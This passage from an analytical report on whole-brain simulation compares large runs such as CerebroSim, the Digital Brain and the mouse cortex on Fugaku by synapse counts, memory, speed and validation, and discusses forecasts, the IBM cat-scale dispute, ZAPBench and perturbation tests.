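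These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the team had used the scans to tune the model. They show that a network of this kind can be adjusted to follow a scan, but not that it would predict one that wasn't used for tuning. Each voxel also averages over so many neurons that very different patterns of spikes could produce the same signal. Wang and Aimone welcome the result but say that such experiments "paint the brain in broad strokes".

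### A hundred trillion synapses on LineShine

In 2026, Feng and colleagues completed the largest run of a whole-brain model so far, simulating CerebroSim on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. CerebroSim has twice as many synapses as the Digital Brain. Its wiring also comes from MRI and diffusion imaging, with 18,432 voxels for the 16 billion neurons of the cortex and only 1,536 for the other 70 billion. The wiring is much coarser outside the cortex, where an average voxel represents about 46 million neurons.

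The synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues thought the biological evidence was too limited to set the parameters for plasticity across a whole brain. Keeping the synapses fixed and random also lets the program regenerate connections when it needs them, which is how the macaque model fitted onto one graphics card. In a smaller test, skipping empty entries in the index of connections cut memory use to 65% of the original, and regenerating the synapses as well cut it to 21.8%.

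The full run may not have needed this. Each node has 576 gigabytes of memory, so the nodes in the run had 10.6 petabytes in total, or 106 bytes per synapse. However, only 64 gigabytes per node is fast memory. Feng and colleagues found that spike delivery sped up when they moved the synapses and their index into fast memory.

The simulation's main advance is in communication. Spikes in this network take about 76 time steps on average to reach their targets, so most don't have to leave at once. The program sends urgent spikes first, then uses the waiting time to send ones that are due later. Spikes heading in the same direction travel together in larger packets, which nodes along the way unpack, sort and pass on. The whole simulation ran 59% to 262% faster than with the standard method, in which every processor receives many spikes it doesn't need.

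The whole-brain model ran about 3.8 times faster on 18,432 nodes than on 4,608, close to the ideal of four, which suggests that communication may not prevent larger runs. A model half the size scaled less well on the full set of nodes, because each node had too little computing to do while it waited for spikes.

Feng and colleagues do not report how much brain time they simulated. The main computation took up to 2,930 seconds, which could have covered a minute of brain activity or a tenth of a second. Their figure of 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s measures how fast the processors worked, not how far the simulated brain advanced. The run is therefore good evidence that a machine can hold and update a network of this size, but its speed can't be compared with that of the other runs.

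There is also little evidence about whether the model behaves like a brain. The team plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from the region that handles touch, about one in 15 million of those simulated, for a normal and an epileptic version of the model. The epileptic version fired more irregularly. The team described this difference from the plots and did not compare either version with recordings from a person.

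### What JUPITER has room for

Golosio and colleagues estimate that their software could run a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer (one that can perform at least 10^18 FLOP/s). This projection matches reports that JUPITER could run a human cortex. The group's largest completed run, on 1,024 graphics processors of another machine, had about 1% as many neurons and 2.6% as many synapses as the projected network.

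The estimate is plausible, but memory would be tight. On the earlier machine, the team put about 2.5 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte processor, or 25 bytes per synapse including everything else the program stores. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses need 2.5 petabytes. JUPITER has about 24,000 processors with 96 gigabytes of fast memory each, or 2.3 petabytes in total. The team would have to use slightly less memory per synapse or move some of the network into slower memory.

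The projected JUPITER network would have enough neurons for a human cortex but too few synapses. Golosio and colleagues describe 35 trillion synapses as roughly 10% of the connections in the human cortex, which implies a total of about 350 trillion. The network would have 29% of that total, or 61% of the lower estimate of 164 trillion. Its connections would also be completely random, with any neuron able to connect to any other. Unlike the Digital Brain, however, it would store each synapse individually, which is necessary to simulate learning or reproduce measured wiring.

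### Whether a realistic model would fit

Wang and Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories argue that the largest supercomputers are already "in the ballpark" for modelling every synapse in a human brain. They note that the Digital Brain had roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses and used roughly a tenth of the computing power of an exascale machine. They expect complexity to be the harder problem from now on. Real synapses learn and often fail at random to pass on a spike, and real neurons have branches that process signals separately. In their view, including all this could require far more computing power than existing machines have.

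The 2025 fly paper by Wang and colleagues, which Aimone also co-wrote, cites the 2024 article as an analysis suggesting that human-scale connectivity with even modest realism will need computing far beyond today's, and probably neuromorphic hardware. This is a much stronger claim than the 2024 article supports. There, Aimone and co-authors present the need only as a possibility and write that they "can only speculate" about how far beyond today's computing it would be.

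The Digital Brain ran 65 times slower than real time, so the case for existing machines is weaker than the comparison of tenths suggests. If the load grows in proportion to synapses, running 170 trillion of them in real time with that program would take about 23 exascale machines, and a quadrillion would take about 136. The earlier estimate for simple neurons was only 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of one such machine. The Digital Brain's neurons fired more often and had four kinds of receptor, which accounts for some of the gap, but much of it must come from processors waiting for data.

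Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic. They estimate that emulating a human brain with five compartments per neuron, the more detailed of their two models, would require a cluster close in capability to Colossus, which the company xAI built to train language models. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because this model omits long-term learning and much else that Wang and Aimone count as realism.

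Memory needs depend on how many synapses a human brain has and on what each one stores:

| Synapses | Fixed weights (8 bytes) | Short-term changes (16 bytes) | Long-term learning as well (24 bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 trillion | 1.4 PB | 2.7 PB | 4.1 PB |
| 500 trillion | 4 PB | 8 PB | 12 PB |
| 1 quadrillion | 8 PB | 16 PB | 24 PB |

El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of memory can hold every version in the first row, including one that learns, but only the simplest version in the second row and none in the third. When Zanichelli and colleagues described Colossus, it had 100,000 H100 chips with a total of 8 petabytes of fast memory, and xAI planned to double that. AI companies have built larger clusters since. LineShine has about 13 petabytes of memory, but only 1.5 petabytes of it is fast. Wang and colleagues put the weights of a quadrillion synapses at one petabyte, which is correct if each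 weight takes one byte, but storing a four-byte address for each synapse's target would raise the total to five petabytes.

Modeling each neuron with 300 compartments would add only about 0.4 petabytes to these figures, but by the earlier estimates, running that model in real time would need ten times El Capitan's peak speed. The mouse cortex run achieved roughly 2% of Fugaku's peak. At 2% of its own peak, El Capitan would run the five-compartment model about ten times slower than real time and the 300-compartment model about 500 times slower.

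The computing power needed to simulate random failures at synapses depends heavily on the method. Drawing one random number whenever a spike reaches a synapse, at about 20 operations each, adds about 10^16 FLOP/s for 170 trillion synapses, or 3% of the five-compartment total. Giving every synapse its own noise at every 0.1-millisecond step would add 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 20 times El Capitan's peak, so a modeller would need a good biological reason to choose this method.

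The groups also treat communication differently. Wang and Aimone consider it the main burden of adding synapses, while the Colossus estimate leaves it out. CerebroSim suggests that good software can keep most communication from adding to the run time, at least with 1,160 synapses per neuron. AI clusters also have fast networks, but these are designed for large, regular exchanges of data, not the tiny messages of a spiking network. The claim that Colossus could run a human brain model is still an untested estimate.

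As with the mouse cortex, slow simulations would be more useful for studying seizures than diseases that develop over months. Simulating ten seconds of activity at 500 times slower than real time would take less than two hours. Wang and Aimone want models that run much faster than real time, so that researchers can also study the slower diseases.

### Forecasts for mouse, marmoset and human

After the Fugaku run, Anton Arkhipov said that "even human-scale simulations, are within reach", according to ICT&health's *Supercomputing brings neuroscience into a new era*. The human cortex has about 1,800 times as many neurons as his team's mouse model, and El Capitan is about four times as fast as Fugaku. If the software worked equally well at that size, we estimate that simulating one second of human cortical activity on El Capitan, at the level of detail his team used, would take about four hours,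 and one minute would take ten days. A demonstration seems possible, but few experiments would be practical.

Jun Igarashi, a co-author of the Fugaku paper, has published a more cautious forecast. He used trends in supercomputers, cell-type classification, connectomics and large-scale recording to estimate when simulating a whole brain at the level of cells would become feasible. His estimates are around 2034 for the mouse, around 2044 for the marmoset (a small monkey) and later than 2044 for humans.

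Forecasts like this depend heavily on which trend sets the pace. If a resource grows by a factor g every two years, the time needed to close a shortfall of F times is

years = 2 · ln(F) / ln(g)

Running a detailed mouse brain simulation in real time would take about 100 times Fugaku's speed, by the earlier estimate. At the growth rates that Zanichelli and colleagues cite, closing a hundredfold gap would take about 8 years if the limit is peak processing speed, 20 if it is memory bandwidth, and 27 if it is bandwidth between chips. The evidence from large runs suggests that the slower trends matter more.

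The 2025 mouse run makes Igarashi's date for the mouse look late if we consider only hardware, since a machine a few times larger than Fugaku could probably simulate the whole brain, though slower than real time. But his forecast also depends on biological data, including measured wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that checking the traced neurons of a whole mouse brain could cost more than $1 billion at present prices. They also describe new software that reportedly makes this checking 84 times faster, so the wiring could be mapped sooner than older trends suggest.

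For humans, the data are much further behind the computers. The Allen Institute says an emulation would need roughly an entire data centre and is probably a few decades away. It says researchers would still have to infer what many neurons do from their connections and molecules, because they can't record from every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a human brain finely enough to trace its wiring would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of raw data, nearly a million times the memory needed to run the five-compartment model with 170 trillion synapses.

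## How to judge whether a run shows that hardware suffices

Announcements of large brain simulations tend to lead with a neuron count and the name of a supercomputer. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the field has no standard criteria for evaluating models, and they include a reporting checklist among the projects a funder could pay for with about $100,000. For now, readers have to look for the relevant figures themselves, in roughly this order:

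1. Neurons, and synapses per neuron. Synapses fill the memory, so it helps to divide one total by the other. A mouse has about 3,100 synapses per neuron and a human at least 2,000. In a mammal, a ratio in the hundreds means a much lighter load than the neuron count suggests, unless the model covers only the cerebellum.
2. Share of the brain. An animal's name may refer to its whole brain, its cortex or a few patches of cortex. IBM called its 2007 network of 8 million neurons "mouse-scale", and two years later Modha (2009) listed the same network as 40% of that scale.
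3. Wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues grade it in four steps: artificial connections, simple statistical rules, complex statistical rules and an accurate connectome. If the wiring is statistical, it also matters whether the program stored the connections or regenerated them, because it would have to store measured ones.
4. Detail per cell. A model cell may be a point or have compartments, and compartments may or may not have active ion channels out in the branches.
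5. Fixed or changing synapses. The survey separates learning over seconds, days and years. A model with fixed synapses can do none of these.
6. Spike rate. Every spike has to reach hundreds or thousands of synapses, so a quiet network usually runs faster. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, put typical rates in the cortex at possibly less than one spike per second, but a seizure or a demanding task would produce more.
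7. Speed and length of the run. A FLOP/s figure can't replace either the slowdown factor or the amount of brain time simulated. Runaway firing can take a while to develop, so a run of a tenth of a second may miss it.
8. Comparison with a living animal. Here the details to look for are what the modellers measured, whether they had already used those measurements to tune the model, and how well a scrambled network or a trivial guess would have scored.

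The table applies these checks to the whole-brain fly model as timed in Brian 2, the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, the macaque visual cortex model and two human-scale runs. Dashes mark missing values.

| | Fly | Mouse | Macaque | Human: Digital Brain | Human: CerebroSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 9 million | 4.13 million | 86 billion | 86 billion |
| Synapses per neuron | 360 contacts, merged into 107 connections | 2,900 | 5,900 | 556 | 1,160 |
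| Share of the brain's neurons | nearly all | 13% | 0.065% | all, by count | all, by count |
| Wiring | measured | statistical | statistical | statistical | statistical |
| Cells | points | hundreds of compartments | points | points | points |
| Synapses | fixed | fixed | fixed | tuned to scans, not stored individually | fixed |
| Spikes per neuron per second | 0.1 | – | 2.5 | 7 to 30 | – |
| Slowdown factor | 4.4 | at most 32 | 15 | 65 to 119 | – |
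| Brain time per run | 1 second | – | up to 100 seconds | – | – |
| Compared with | feeding and grooming in live flies | single cells in tissue | 140 neurons in one monkey, scans of six | scans also used for tuning | no recordings |

None of these runs does well on every check. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published simulations from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions and found none that scored highly on all ten. The best entries in the table come from different runs, which makes it easy to overestimate what computers can do. One team has used measured wiring, another has used detailed cells and others have simulated 86 billion neurons, but nobody has combined all three in one model, which would need far more computing power than any of the runs used.

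### From a run to a claim about hardware

The argument from a successful run usually goes like this:

- The machine ran a model of this size and detail.
- That size and detail is enough for emulation.
- Therefore the hardware suffices.

The first seven checks establish what the machine ran, but only the comparison with a living animal tests whether the simulation includes enough detail. That comparison is needed however large the computer is.

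The argument also assumes that an emulation would be no harder to run than the model was. This is doubtful if the model was a random network with fixed synapses, because measured brain wiring is less even and a brain that learns needs memory for every changed synapse. The checks on wiring, plasticity and spike rate help to show how much harder an emulation would be to run.

SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* mixes a claim about the machine with a claim about biology. It quotes Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute as saying that such simulations can run "effectively with enough computing power", and the Fugaku run supports this. The article's introduction also says that the digital brain "behaves like a real one", but an animation of a resting cortex is very little evidence for that.

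Markus Diesmann, who leads the planned human-scale work on JUPITER, says in Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that large networks "can do qualitatively different things than small ones". If he is right, that is a good reason to run models at full size, but researchers would still have to check that brains do the same things. In the same article, Thomas Nowotny distinguishes simulations "of the size of a brain" from simulations of the brain.

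A successful run with simplified neurons gives only a lower bound on the hardware an emulation needs, because if real neurons do more than point neurons, emulating them could take much more arithmetic. For a human brain, the earlier estimates range from 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for simple neurons to 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s for neurons with 300 compartments, a 4,000-fold difference. A machine that can run the simple model may therefore be too slow for more detailed ones.

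A slow run can also mislead, because the software may be at fault. SpiNNaker ran the Potjans-Diesmann circuit 20 times slower than real time until engineers redistributed the work, and then the same machine ran it in real time. We can blame the hardware only if we know the program came close to a physical limit, such as the machine's peak speed or memory bandwidth. The mouse simulation on Fugaku ran 32 times slower than real time but probably used less than 2% of the machine's peak speed, so it shows only that Fugaku can run the simulation at least that fast.

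Running out of memory is better evidence that a machine is inadequate, because rearranging the work won't help if the measured connections don't fit even after compression.

Hardware can be shown to suffice even when the model is wrong, if it is fast enough for a much more detailed model. The current fly model doesn't show how much detail is needed to emulate a fly, but a single graphics card has enough rated speed even for 300 compartments per neuron. There is no such margin for a human brain.

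### The dispute over IBM's "cat-scale" simulation

In November 2009, a team from IBM and Berkeley Lab won a Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing, for a network that Berkeley Lab (2009) said "exceeds the scale of a cat cortex". Dharmendra Modha, who led the IBM side, gives the size as 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses in one place, and 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses in another, or about 5,300 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. The network modeled each neuron as a point, much of its wiring followed statistics from a study of cat cortex, and its synapses could change with learning. The machine had 144 terabytes of memory, or 14 to 17 bytes per synapse, close to the 16 bytes estimated earlier for a synapse with a plasticity rule.

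Henry Markram, whose Blue Brain project in Switzerland was building a much more detailed model of rat cortex, responded with a furious letter to IBM. According to Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM’s Cat Brain Simulation as “Shameful and Unethical” Hoax* (2009), he called the work "a hoax and a PR stunt" and said his own team could immediately load a network of points onto such a machine. His scientific objection was that the cells had "no branches; no detailed ion channels", as quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009).

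Modha had not claimed to have built a cat's brain. Before the announcement, he said the simulation was "not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function", according to the Kurzweil Library. On his website he wrote that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat", and that one purpose of the simulator was to help design a new kind of chip. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that he kept correcting journalists who left out the word "scale". It also quotes Ben Chandler of Boston University, who worked on a rival project. Chandler doubted that other neural simulators could handle 147,000 processors and was impressed that the workload varied by only 0.3% between cores.

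Markram was right that the run was not evidence that IBM had simulated a cat's brain, but calling it a "hoax" was unfair. IBM had done something difficult by running a network of that size, and the prize was for computing. The publicity was confusing, though. Berkeley Lab's release described a "near real-time" simulation of "a brain", while Modha reported that the simulations ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, or 83 times slower for the largest model.

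Markram had not solved the problem he was complaining about either. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published by Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung asked how anyone could know that Markram's own model, Blue Brain, was any better. Its neurons had hundreds of compartments, but it placed synapses at random where the cells' branches touched, and it had no agreed criterion for success. Seung thought more realistic cells did not make up for wiring that might be wrong. *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours* (2010) identifies the crux of the dispute as the question of what it means to model a cat brain, which more computing power could not have settled.

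Each side also made a forecast for about 2019. Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years. Modha thought that a human-scale simulation in near real time might be possible with 10^18 FLOP/s and 4 petabytes of memory. His figure for speed can be reproduced from the 2009 run, which covered 4.5% of a human cortex at 1/83 of real time on a machine of 0.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s:

0.5 × 10^15 × 83 / 0.045 = 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s

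This assumes that computing time grows only in proportion to network size. El Capitan now exceeds both of Modha's requirements, yet the fastest human-scale run with a published speed was 65 times slower than real time.

IEEE Spectrum said in 2009 that nobody had simulated even a fruit fly reacting to drinking sugar water. The 2024 fly model does roughly that, using point neurons, the kind Markram dismissed. They worked for that circuit because the wiring came from a real fly and the team tested the model's predictions on live flies. Neither was possible for IBM's cat simulation.

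A similar dispute over the fly began in March 2026. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) credited Eon's fly with "91% behavior accuracy", but that was the 2024 brain model's score without a body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that no fly neuroscientist would have objected if Eon had only claimed to be the first to join brain and body models of this kind in a closed loop.

### If a fly neuron needs 100 times more computation

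Suppose researchers find that an adequate fly model needs 100 times as much computation per neuron as the integrate-and-fire model. The simple neuron takes 40,000 operations per simulated second, so the new one would take 4 million. That is slightly more than the five-compartment neuron in the earlier estimates, and at the top of the range of 0.3 to 4 million that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a mouse neuron. With N neurons, S synapses, three spikes per second and two operations per delivery, running a brain in real time would take

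N × 4,000,000 + S × 3 × 2 FLOP/s

The second row of the table gives the results. The third row assumes the same total for the fly but puts the extra work in the synapses, at about 11,100 operations per synapse per second. The last row applies the factor of 100 to the five-compartment neuron instead of the simple one.

| FLOP/s for real time | Fly | Mouse | Macaque | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 5.9 × 10^9 | 4.1 × 10^12 | 4.0 × 10^14 | 4.5 × 10^15 |
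| 100 times more per neuron | 5.6 × 10^11 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 2.6 × 10^16 | 3.5 × 10^17 |
| Same fly total, extra work in synapses | 5.6 × 10^11 | 2.4 × 10^15 | 2.7 × 10^17 | 1.9 × 10^18 |
| 100 times the five-compartment neuron | 4.8 × 10^13 | 2.4 × 10^16 | 2.2 × 10^18 | 3.0 × 10^19 |

In every row, the fly's requirement stays below the rated speed of one H100. Moving the extra work from neurons to synapses does not change that requirement, but multiplies the mouse's by about nine, the macaque's by ten and the human's by five, because these animals have more synapses per neuron. A finding that flies need "100 times more computation" would therefore be of little use for planning unless it came with a breakdown between neurons and synapses.

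If software on El Capitan reached 2% of the machine's measured speed of 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, a human brain would run about 10 times slower than real time with the extra work in the neurons, 54 times slower with the extra work in the synapses, and 850 times slower in the last row. At the same 2%, a mouse brain would run in real time in all of these cases, if the work could be divided finely enough among the processors.

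The memory requirement would change much less. Even if each neuron needed 10,000 bytes instead of 100, the detailed human model would grow only from 2.7 to about 3.6 petabytes.

The factor for a fly may be wrong for a mammal, however. It could be too low because the mammalian cortex has large, branching cells, or too high because a small brain has few cells, so some of them do several jobs. The fly's giant CT1 cell, for example, has parts that behave like separate neurons, whereas most human neurons are the cerebellum's small granule cells. If simple models were enough for the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons and only the other 17 billion needed 100 times more computation, the human figure in the second row would drop from 3.5 × 10^17 to about 7 × 10^16.

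Seung also cautions that lessons from the smallest nervous systems may exaggerate how much depends on the properties of individual cells. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons of about 100 types, so nearly every left-right pair of neurons may need its own model. A human brain has far fewer types than neurons, which makes the wiring relatively more important. The fly's visual system is closer to the mammalian case, with 64 types among the 45,669 neurons in the model described earlier.

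Researchers can test whether the fly's factor applies to the mouse without emulating a mouse brain. They can record from a mouse neuron in tissue, build models of it with one, five and 300 compartments, and compare how well each predicts the cell's spikes. This would show how much computation is needed per cell, but not whether the remaining errors matter once millions of cells are connected.

### Predicting recorded activity

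To test a whole model, researchers need cell-by-cell recordings from most of a brain, and the larval zebrafish is the only vertebrate in which they can currently make them. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded from one such fish to create *ZAPBench*, a public forecasting test. They held the six-day-old fish still under a microscope, left its tail free to move and showed it moving patterns, flashes and other scenes for two hours. Calcium imaging recorded the activity of 71,721 neurons every 0.914 seconds.

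A model receives either about 4 seconds or about 4 minutes of activity and has to predict roughly the next 30 seconds. The score at h steps ahead is the average error over all N neurons:

error(h) = (1/N) · sum over neurons of |predicted(h) − recorded(h)|

The organisers average this over many starting times. They kept the last part of most viewing conditions for testing, and held one condition out of training altogether. They also set two simple baselines. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average, and the other predicts the neuron's usual response to that point in a repeating stimulus.

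Most models beat the baselines, but not by enough to suggest that they had captured how the brain works. With the short context, only 53 of 120 runs beat the stimulus baseline at the end of the 30 seconds. With the long context, a model that predicted each neuron from its own past alone did about as well as more elaborate ones. So a model can do well on this test, at least compared with current models, without representing any connections between neurons.

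Lueckmann and colleagues deliberately allow such "black box" models, and the benchmark is useful for comparing methods. But a winning entry could be a simulation without being an emulation, as this report uses those terms. The recording is also too slow to test spike timing, since a program with 0.1-millisecond steps would take 9,140 steps between consecutive images. Nobody knows the best possible score, because some of the brain's activity is random or depends on smells, touches and other influences the experimenters did not control.

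Adding biological equations to a model doesn't remove the problem if the model also learns an unconstrained correction. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a hybrid model for ZAPBench that adjusts each neuron's biophysical parameters according to its recent activity. The model also learns a system-wide correction to stand in for the missing connectome. This is a sensible way to improve forecasts, but the correction can hide errors in the equations.

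The benchmark will become more informative when the connectome of the same fish is ready. Specialists were still checking the traced cells when the benchmark appeared. With the finished connectome, modellers could enter the same model twice, once with the measured wiring and once with a shuffled version. If the model predicted new activity better with the measured wiring, that would be evidence that it was using the fish's actual circuits.

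### Response to perturbation

A model can predict neural activity perfectly and still be wrong about what causes it. Suppose neuron C makes neuron A fire one second later and neuron B fire two seconds later. B always repeats what A did a second before. If C is missing from the recording, a model in which A drives B will predict B perfectly. But if an experimenter silences A in both the model and the brain, the model's B will stop firing while the real B continues.

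For this reason, Zanichelli and colleagues want tests to include responses to controlled perturbations as well as forecasts of activity. In a good test, the modellers would publish their predictions before the experimenters stimulated or silenced any neurons. The experimenters would choose those neurons from all over the brain and report how often predicting "no effect" would have been right.

Such tests also help in choosing hardware. If a five-compartment model predicts the results and a point-neuron model doesn't, the point-neuron run needed less compute but was too simple, however many neurons it had.

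### The embodied Turing test

Zador and colleagues propose an embodied Turing test, which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living species. It extends Turing's original test, which a machine passes if a human judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. The researchers suggest starting with worms and flies and working up through fish and rodents to primates, using recordings of real behaviour for comparison. In 2023 they wrote that no AI system was close to passing.

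The test was designed to improve AI, so a program may pass with no model neurons at all. Passing would show that the program's outputs match the animal's, but not whether it works like a brain. The Transmitter reported on a walking fly body driven by a worm's nervous system, which shows how far a trained connection between brain and body can make up for the wrong brain. To test an emulation, experimenters would also need to use perturbations, silencing the same neurons in the animal and the model and comparing what each then did.

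Seung objected that a Turing test is useful only once a simulation is close to the real thing, and that researchers need to know before then whether they are heading in the right direction. Breaking the test into smaller tasks partly answers this objection. Researchers could first test whether a model moves towards food, then whether it avoids threats, and then whether it finds its way back to a place it has visited.

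Tests of memory would require much more from the hardware than tests of brief movements. If a mouse takes ten days to learn a task, a model that runs 32 times slower than real time would take 320 days to learn it, and it would need synapses that change.
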